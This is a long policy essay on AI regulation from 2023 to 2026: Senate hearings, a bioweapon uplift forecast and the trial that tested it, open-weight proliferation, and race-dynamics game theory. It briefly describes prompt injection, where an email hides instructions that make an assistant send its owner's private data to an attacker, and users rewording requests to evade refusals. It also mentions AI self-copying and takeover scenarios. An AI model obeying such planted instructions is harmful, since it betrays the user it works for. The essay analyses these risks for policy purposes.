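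The reactor figure is more solid than the AI one, because engineers can work out much of a reactor's risk from how its parts behave, whereas the forecasters had only their judgement. Grace and colleagues mention that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was asked. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few famous people, but poor evidence for 5% or any other figure that a legislator might put into a cost-benefit analysis.

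### The Senate hearing of 25 July 2023

On 25 July, four days after the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments, Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held another hearing on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists three witnesses: Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. All three had signed the Statement on AI Risk. Blumenthal said he had heard the word "scary" again and again from the public since the previous hearing.

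Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. The shorter timelines worried him most, because they would leave too little time to develop protections. He estimated that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not show how he had arrived at that number. He also wanted governments to fund research on countermeasures, since bad actors would ignore the rules.

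Russell proposed that regulators force companies to withdraw systems that break the rules, and that each system have a kill switch in case it breaks into other computers or copies itself. A company that could lose its product would have a strong motive to find out how the product works.

The senators heard several timetables and sometimes confused them. In his opening statement, Amodei estimated that AI could give dangerous help with biology in two to three years. Blumenthal later suggested that all the witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. Amodei replied that truly autonomous systems would take longer than the biological risks, though perhaps not much longer, and Bengio added that the wait might be a few years or a couple of decades. A legislator who missed these replies would have thought the witnesses had made a much stronger case for an emergency than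 they had.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Amodei's warning is the most useful of the 2023 claims about catastrophe because it gives a timeframe. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by when they would arrive. He described bias, misinformation and threats to privacy as already present or imminent. He considered threats to humanity as a whole long-term, and thought their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to tackle directly through policy. He asked the senators to concentrate on what could happen in two to three years, above all in biology.

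Amodei explained that certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply it. They found that the systems of the time could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that by 2025 or 2026 AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put appropriate guardrails in place. This would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

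Outsiders could not check the tests because Amodei described them only in outline. He offered private briefings to any senator who wanted one, and reported that officials who had been briefed found the results disquieting. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for a weapon, but without the details the public could not tell how many pieces were missing.

Amodei called the extrapolation "straightforward". He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying three quantities:

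- the number of chips used in training, which was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 per year;
- the speed of the chips, which was doubling every one to two years;
- the effectiveness of the algorithms, which was roughly doubling every year.

Together these give growth of about 6 to 20 times per year, or about 30 to 400 times in two years. But this is growth in inputs, and the dispute over emergent abilities showed that inputs are a poor guide to any particular skill. Amodei's warning was about a particular skill. His forecast was reasonable, but the growth rates could not be used to work out when models would gain that skill.

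### Testing the warning

The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Whether he was right depends on how strong a claim he was making. The most cautious reading is that developers would no longer be able to rule out that their models gave serious help with weapons. A stronger reading is that the models would give such help to people with some technical training. The strongest is that they would enable complete novices to do the work.

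In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Separate programs, called classifiers, monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are very large.

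Anthropic adopted these measures as a precaution. Its policy requires the higher level of protection whenever the company has not established that a model is far enough below a danger threshold, and Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed that protection. The decision therefore shows only that the company could no longer rule out the danger.

A randomised trial that summer tested the claim about novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 with its safety classifiers off.

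The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks, up to 39 sessions in all. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure of success was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

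Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the procedures, the share of people who got that far was higher with AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

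The trial is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against a moderate one. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both how well novices would do in general and how much AI would help them.

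How participants worked may matter more than the headline result. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and novices had trouble spotting the mistakes. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. In his testimony, Amodei treated the missing pieces as knowledge, but for a novice some of them are manual skills.

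Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the worst case. A determined group could train for longer than eight weeks, use newer models or connect them to better tools. But an attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, and combine tasks that the trial kept separate. The trial is evidence against the view that AI turned novices into weapon-makers as of mid-2025, but it provides much weaker evidence about people with more training.

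Anthropic has assessed whether its 2026 models could help those people. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the company's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In July 2026, three years after the hearing, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having these capabilities in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. It had already done the same for a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.

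A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's outside review of the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that the company's conclusion rested mostly on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice when people tested it. The version Anthropic releases for general use has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

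The system cards support the middle reading, that AI would seriously help people with some technical training, and suggest that this help arrived near the end of Amodei's two to three years. They are weaker evidence than a trial, because treating a model as having a capability is partly a precaution and because the company that made the forecast is also judging whether it came true. Not every new model reached the same level. In June 2026, Anthropic said, though with uncertainty, that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons.

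Amodei predicted that AI would gain an ability and said it would be dangerous if guardrails were missing, so the absence of an attack would not have refuted him. By the time AI systems seemed to be gaining that ability, at least Anthropic had installed some guardrails. A legislator who took the warning seriously in 2023 would have had about three years to make such safeguards compulsory, a short but not impossible time to pass a major law.

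### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics thought the catastrophe argument was itself doing harm. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper replied to the pause letter that hypothetical future risks were drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing. *Nature* repeated the complaint in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies and made it harder to regulate the damage AI was already doing to society.

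The objection can hold even if extinction is possible. It depends on attention being limited, so that more concern about one danger leaves less for another. An experiment can test whether this is true of the public.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The participants then rated how much various dangers worried them.

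Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with and remained so. The distraction objection is therefore wrong in its simplest form, which holds that people who read that AI could end humanity stop caring about harms such as biased hiring software.

AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. But when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the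 existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with a median extinction estimate of 5%, since people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

Survey participants can be very worried about six things at once, but a Senate subcommittee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and floor time spent on one bill is unavailable for others. The experiments also measured people's reactions to a few headlines, whereas Gebru and *Nature* were concerned about months of lobbying and press coverage. The politicians' agenda could have changed even if public opinion did not.

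There are signs that official attention moved toward extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety noted in June 2023 that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier, and that the administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk. But this concern did not displace other subjects at the July hearing. All the witnesses had signed the extinction statement, yet *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, records that the chair also asked about immediate threats to elections. Russell's written testimony discussed bias, manipulation, deepfakes and employment at length.

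The Center for AI Safety replied to the critics that the same measures could often deal with both kinds of harm. It endorsed a proposal by the AI Now Institute to make developers legally liable for what their systems do, which would cover anything from copyright infringement to help with a chemical weapon. The reply is convincing for liability but less so for the testing of new models, where somebody has to decide what to test first. Amodei recommended giving national security risks "top priority" because he thought they were both severe and close, and added that the tests could also cover bias, privacy and misinformation. But a regulator with few staff who followed his order might never reach the rest of the list, and a survey of the public cannot detect this kind of distraction.

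## The argument for acting before harm appears

Advocates of early regulation argued that a dangerous model could spread beyond anyone's control before its danger became clear. They were replying to the view that, even if AI could cause a catastrophe, new laws should wait for evidence of danger. Governments often regulate this way, which spares them from guarding against harms that never come.

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in a July 2023 white paper. Two of its six main authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, companies that the proposed rules would cover. The others came from research bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The authors noted that they did not all endorse every claim and were not speaking for their employers. Their affiliations are a good reason to scrutinize any proposal that would burden newcomers, but readers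 can check the reasoning about timing without trusting the authors.

### Three problems

The unexpected capabilities problem is that nobody can list in advance everything a model can do. A foundation model can be used for so many tasks that developers cannot test them all, and its abilities can change after release when customers fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI released the model. They also quote Amodei as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

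Even when a developer knows about a dangerous ability, it may be unable to stop people from using it, a difficulty called the deployment safety problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the message sends the attacker its owner's private data. Developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones, because advertisers and propagandists use the same skill at persuasive writing, so nearly every attempt to block bad uses also blocks some good ones.

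The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread to people whom no regulator can reach. A developer may publish a model's weights, a competitor may build something equivalent, or a thief may copy the model, possibly before its release. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one to two years. They gave five examples of how long it took:

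| Original model | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | Its maker, Nvidia, published it, and fake social media accounts were using its faces later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA | Users posted the weights online without Meta's permission | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers imitated it with a model called Alpaca | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
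| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Outside researchers built and published a similarly capable model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

These examples differ in how widely and how fully capabilities spread. LLaMA's leak put exact copies within reach of anyone with the hardware, whereas Gopher gave GPT-3's abilities to one more large company. Alpaca was only a partial success. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later research suggests such imitations do not match the larger model. They also warn that the examples may not be typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial. The examples are good evidence that capabilities can spread quickly, but not that the spread did serious damage.

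The argument for acting early combines the three problems. A developer could release a model without knowing it has a dangerous ability, and by the time a user discovers that ability, criminals or hostile governments could have their own copies. A regulator who had waited for the discovery could punish the developer but could not recall the copies.

### The lesson of social media

The senators at the hearing of 16 May reached a similar conclusion from experience. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had missed its chance to act. He wanted it to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Senator Durbin said the committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue that had gone without attention for almost two decades. Senator Coons expected the consequences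 of generative AI to exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude.

Senator Graham illustrated what delay could mean for a family with the example of a mother who tells a company three times that people are using its app to bully her child. The company has promised to prevent bullying but never answers, the child dies by suicide, and Section 230 stops the mother from suing. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that nobody should want to repeat that, and Altman said yes.

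Congress made two mistakes with social media. It acted early by passing Section 230 in 1996, years before Facebook or YouTube existed, and it later responded slowly once the harms were visible. Section 230 protected companies instead of restricting them, so it is not evidence that early restrictions go wrong, but it does show that an early choice can be very hard to undo.

Altman thought the comparison was misleading and told Senator Amy Klobuchar that "this is not social media". A person using ChatGPT works alone with a tool and can check or change what it produces, although the result may then spread through social media. Marcus drew a more useful distinction between reproducing content and generating it. A social media company can say that a user wrote a harmful post, but a company whose own model wrote the text has a much weaker excuse. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming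 Section 230's protection. If courts agree that the law does not cover AI models, Congress can avoid repeating its 1996 mistake simply by not giving AI companies similar protection.

Open-weight AI models are harder to regulate late than social media platforms. A law passed 20 years late can still make a company change a platform that runs on its own computers, but no law can change a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The senators' comparison therefore understates the harm from delay for open-weight models, but is about right for models that stay on their developers' computers.

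### When it pays to act early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Senator Cory Booker gave a good example at the hearing, without using the term. The car solved New York's horse manure problem, but tens of thousands of people now die on American roads every year, and several federal agencies regulate cars. Congress created most of those agencies after Americans had built their suburbs around driving.

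Suppose a government is considering a rule that costs 10 and would halve the probability of a disaster that would cost 1,000. If the probability without the rule is p, the rule prevents 500p of damage on average, which is more than it costs when p is above 2%. More generally, a rule is worth having when p is greater than C/(rD), where C is the cost of the rule, D is the cost of the disaster, and r is the share of the risk that the rule removes.

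This calculation compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn more. Suppose that after a year it will know for certain whether the disaster is coming. Acting now costs 10 + 500p on average. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If the danger is real and a late rule still works, the government pays 10 for the rule and faces half the expected damage, for a total of 510. But there is a chance q that the delay has made the rule useless, perhaps because the weights are already public, and then the cost is the full 1,000. The average cost of waiting is therefore p × [510(1 − q) + 1,000q], and acting now is cheaper when p is greater than 1/(1 + 49q).

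| Chance that waiting makes the rule useless (q) | Acting now is cheaper if the probability of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, so never |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

If a late rule would work just as well, it is better to wait, even if disaster is quite likely. If waiting would certainly make the rule useless, the threshold for acting now falls back to a 2% chance of disaster. The case for acting early is therefore stronger when the harm is irreversible and weaker when governments can learn by waiting. Real governments never learn everything in a year, so waiting is worth less than these figures suggest.

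Altman's defence of releasing models in stages depends on the same chance to learn. He told Coons that OpenAI releases systems while they are still weak so that people can find their limits and work out what rules the systems need. He thought building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. Releasing in stages is reasonable for a company that can withdraw its model when something goes wrong, but much riskier for one that publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

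The calculation cannot settle the matter, because people disagree about the numbers. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI is below the 2% threshold. The AI researchers' 5% is above it, but would justify acting now only if q were above about 39%. The harm from extinction would also be far more than 100 times the burden of any plausible rule. If the harm is set at 100,000 instead of 1,000, the now-or-never threshold drops to 0.02%, well below both groups' estimates, but almost any rule would then be justified, including bad ones. The assumption that the rule halves the risk matters just as much. If the rule removed only 2% of the risk of the original disaster, acting would not be justified until the disaster was at least 50% likely.

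Anderljung and colleagues listed this balance between early action and better information among their open questions. They still concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action, because a working regulatory system takes a long time to build and AI develops quickly. They suggested that governments could begin with safety standards, reporting duties and the hiring of experts, and require licences only for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. These first steps impose little burden and would be useful even if the worst fears turned out to be wrong. This approach is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

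The white paper also proposes restrictions for models whose safety tests are inconclusive. The developer would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for new ways of making the model more dangerous. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the restrictions could end. Society would still have a chance to learn while the developer controlled the weights.

### The danger of rules that come too early

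Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature government action could lead to "ossification", in which rules harden around an early and poor understanding of the technology. Heavy or badly aimed rules could also slow research on making AI safe and reliable, worsening the problem they were meant to solve. They proposed updating the requirements regularly with technical advice, which is sensible, but the senators' experience with Section 230 gives little reason to expect Congress to manage it. The calculation above gives the rule a fixed cost of 10. If the rule does more damage than expected and nobody can repeal it, raising that cost to 50, the now-or-never threshold rises from 2% to 10%.

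In October 2023, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a related objection. Its more than 1,800 signatories included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and LeCun. They agreed that people can abuse openly available models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against society-wide harm. They also warned that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation.

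Some signatories had a commercial interest in openness, much as some of the white paper's authors had a commercial interest in rules that large companies could afford. LeCun's employer, Meta, published the weights of its models, as did the French company Mistral, whose chief executive also signed. But the statement did not oppose regulation itself. In November 2023, Mozilla told senators that binding rules should be part of the response to AI.

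The signatories argued mainly that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This works well for ordinary software, where an outsider finds a flaw, the maintainers fix it and users install the new version. It works less well for a model with a dangerous ability, because people who want that ability can keep the old copy. Still, outside researchers need access to weights for much of their work on how models function and fail. If governments restrict open models too early, they may learn more slowly about the dangers they are trying to prevent.

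### What a model adds to existing dangers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people were often measuring the wrong thing. Several of the paper's 25 authors had also signed Mozilla's statement. They wanted to know a model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines or older software. A chatbot that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia may sound alarming, but it adds little. Their test has six steps:

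1. Name the threat, the people who would carry it out and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons. Six did not complete every step, so on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger to society, though this did not make them wrong.

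The paper then worked through two cases of its own. The first was automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same AI models, and the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. It rated the marginal risk as low at the time.

They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a user could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the model with people who had no special skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and they had already harmed real people. The authors thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, though governments could still act against versions built for this purpose and against distribution of the images. This is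 probably the best example in either paper of why waiting can fail, because the models had already spread too widely to control by the time the harm was clear.

Both groups accept the idea of marginal risk. Anderljung and colleagues had written that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm beyond what people could do without the model. The two groups disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues were reluctant to infer a risk that nobody had measured, while Anderljung and colleagues wanted precautions in place because the measurements might come too late. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their test cannot deal with "unknown unknowns", which are what the unexpected capabilities problem is about. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over, and their test does not weigh the benefits of release against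 the risks.

Governments can gather evidence of risk before anyone is harmed. The laboratory trial that compared novices with and without AI, for example, measured marginal risk without waiting for an attack. A government that pays for such trials early will have to guess less. But each trial covers only the models of its time, and Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring result on software flaws depends on their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

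### How quickly open models catch up

Proliferation has been faster than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues described. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, a difference in capability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

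These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the leading Chinese developers of open models make strong models but probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed laboratories in the United States do. But even a ten-month gap is shorter than the lower end of the 2023 range.

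The gap between open-weight and closed models matters most where a model could help an attacker, and governments have measured it for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it was released, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

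Software exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, show what such a gap means in practice. When a developer fixes a flaw, the fix can reveal it to attackers, who can then target people who have not yet updated. Anthropic tested its closed model Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model produced eight working exploits without human help. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differed, so they do not measure the delay exactly, but they make Kapoor and colleagues' assumption of a stable balance between attackers and defenders much harder to rely on than it was in 2024.

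Z.ai seems to have taken the danger seriously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that the company released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Once the weights were published, however, Z.ai could no longer control who used the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, and they can keep that restriction in place indefinitely.

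Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own AI engineers is much better placed than a hospital to use a new model.

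The gap between closed and open-weight models is roughly how much notice a government gets before a dangerous ability seen in a closed model appears in one that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. A gap of four to seven months may be enough to fix important software or warn hospitals, but it leaves very little time to draft and pass a law. This supports giving a regulator its powers and staff in advance, even if the detailed rules have to wait for evidence.

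It gives weaker support to a national ban on publishing powerful models. An American ban would not stop Z.ai, a Chinese company, from releasing weights that Americans could download. In the earlier calculation, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk instead of half is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 10% likely. As of August 2026, the American government had not tried even a voluntary approach to open models. The Next Web reported that month that the White House's new framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently did not cover open ones.

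## The argument that companies could not restrain themselves

In 2023, advocates of regulation argued that binding rules were more urgent because competition made AI companies unlikely to hold back when a model looked dangerous. A company that slowed down for safety, they said, would lose ground to one that did not. Unusually, several of the companies said this about themselves. Critics suspected that these companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford to comply with.

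### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each choose between racing ahead and slowing down to do more safety work. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the companies, not for the public.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4) than by slowing down too (3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2) than by slowing down (1). B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise to slow down can get 4 by racing.

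If the government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races, a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing down. If both race, each gets 0, so either would do better to slow down and get 1. Both companies therefore slow down and get 3, and neither pays the penalty. A company can thus sincerely want a law that restricts it, provided the law also restricts its competitor.

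Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender, but a penalty of 2 works only if the chance of detection is above one half. *To regulate or not* (2019), a more complex model of an AI race, includes a chance of detection at every step as a simple form of regulation.

The remedy is weaker if B is in a country where the law does not apply. B races, and A can either slow down and get 1 or race, pay the penalty and get 0. The law does make A slow down, but it leaves A worse off than in an unregulated race, where it would have got 2. A therefore has a reason to lobby against the law or, as *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) suggests some companies may do, move abroad. Senator Graham made a similar point at the May 2023 hearing, telling Altman that no world organisation would get AI right without dealing with China. Altman agreed that controls needed global effect. According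 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he had already suggested that the United States could set standards for other countries because of its power over the AI companies and the chip supply chain.

### What the game leaves out

The payoffs above are made up, and researchers have tried to derive more realistic ones. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two companies that split a market worth b each round in proportion to their speed. Safety work costs c, and a company that skips it moves s times as fast. A careful company facing a careless one therefore earns b/(s + 1) − c, while its rival earns sb/(s + 1).

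*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. In each round, a careful company facing a careless one earns 0.6, while the careless one earns 2.4. Two careful companies earn 1 each, and two careless ones earn 2 each. The company that has made the most progress when the race ends also wins a prize of 100. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so even a company that is careless throughout against a careful rival earns only about 22 from the rounds themselves, far less than the prize. Carelessness carries no penalty at first, but each unsafe choice adds to a risk that the company faces later.

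*Both eyes open* (2023) finds that companies will develop AI safely without regulation if the risks to them are high enough. It also finds a "dilemma zone", where society would prefer companies to develop AI safely but they do not. In the simple game, a company that expects to lose more than 1 from an accident caused by racing will slow down by itself, just as if it faced a penalty. If it expects to lose only 0.5, it will race, even if the public would lose 500 from the same accident.

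Companies also interact more than once. Suppose each agrees to slow down for as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other cheats. Cheating raises a company's payoff by 1 immediately but lowers it by 1 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 50%. The agreement only works if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company thinks the current round will decide everything, so the belief that the first company to build AGI will win a decisive advantage is a cause of the race.

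A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), adds "enmity", or how much a company minds a rival's victory. With two equally matched companies and enmity e, each company's expected payoff is the probability of avoiding disaster multiplied by (1 − e/2). If e is 0, a company does not mind who wins and has no reason to cut safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar promise, that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values and help it if that project came close to building AGI first.

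Real companies also have more than two options. They can do more safety testing and stay in the race, and some customers will pay for a product they trust. The model explains well why companies may cut safety work that is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, but it gives much less reason to expect them to neglect cheap precautions or faults that would embarrass them in public.

### How executives made the argument in 2023

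OpenAI warned in its technical report on GPT-4 that "racing dynamics" could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. Forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months and publicising it more quietly would reduce this effect. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, also published in March 2023, warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

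Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in May that building AI responsibly was the only race that really mattered. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had sounded eager to compete with Google in February, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Marcus, an outsider to the same contest, told the senators that the battle over search engines had forced Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and put less emphasis on safety. Marcus had decided to work on policy because Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. Companies had withdrawn two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after the systems misbehaved. Marcus said he would have temporarily withdrawn the Bing chatbot too, but Microsoft did not. Its decision is what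 one would expect if the race argument were right, but one decision cannot show that competition was the reason.

Senator Durbin was surprised to hear large companies "plead with us to regulate them", since many senators had built careers on the opposite view. He described their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

When Senator Hawley asked about the pause letter, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but had seen nothing dangerous enough to prevent it from training a new model. He also asked what would happen when the six months were over. He preferred requiring models to meet safety standards, and expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and would have to pause. He did not say that competitors gave OpenAI no choice but to continue.

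The senators made the competitive argument themselves. Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would not wait. Senator Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed. In the game, a company that stops alone gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2 and leaves the lead to a competitor that may be less careful.

The argument is a reason not to expect a company to stop, but it is a poor excuse for joining the race. Anyone who founds an AI company to make the race safer also adds a competitor. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Nor is the argument an excuse for skipping safety measures that a company can take alone. Blumenthal told the witnesses that the industry did not have to wait for Congress, and Montgomery agreed.

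### The charge of regulatory capture

A company that asks for regulation may want protection from competitors. In the classic account of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot meet them. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Marcus warned the senators about rules that achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players".

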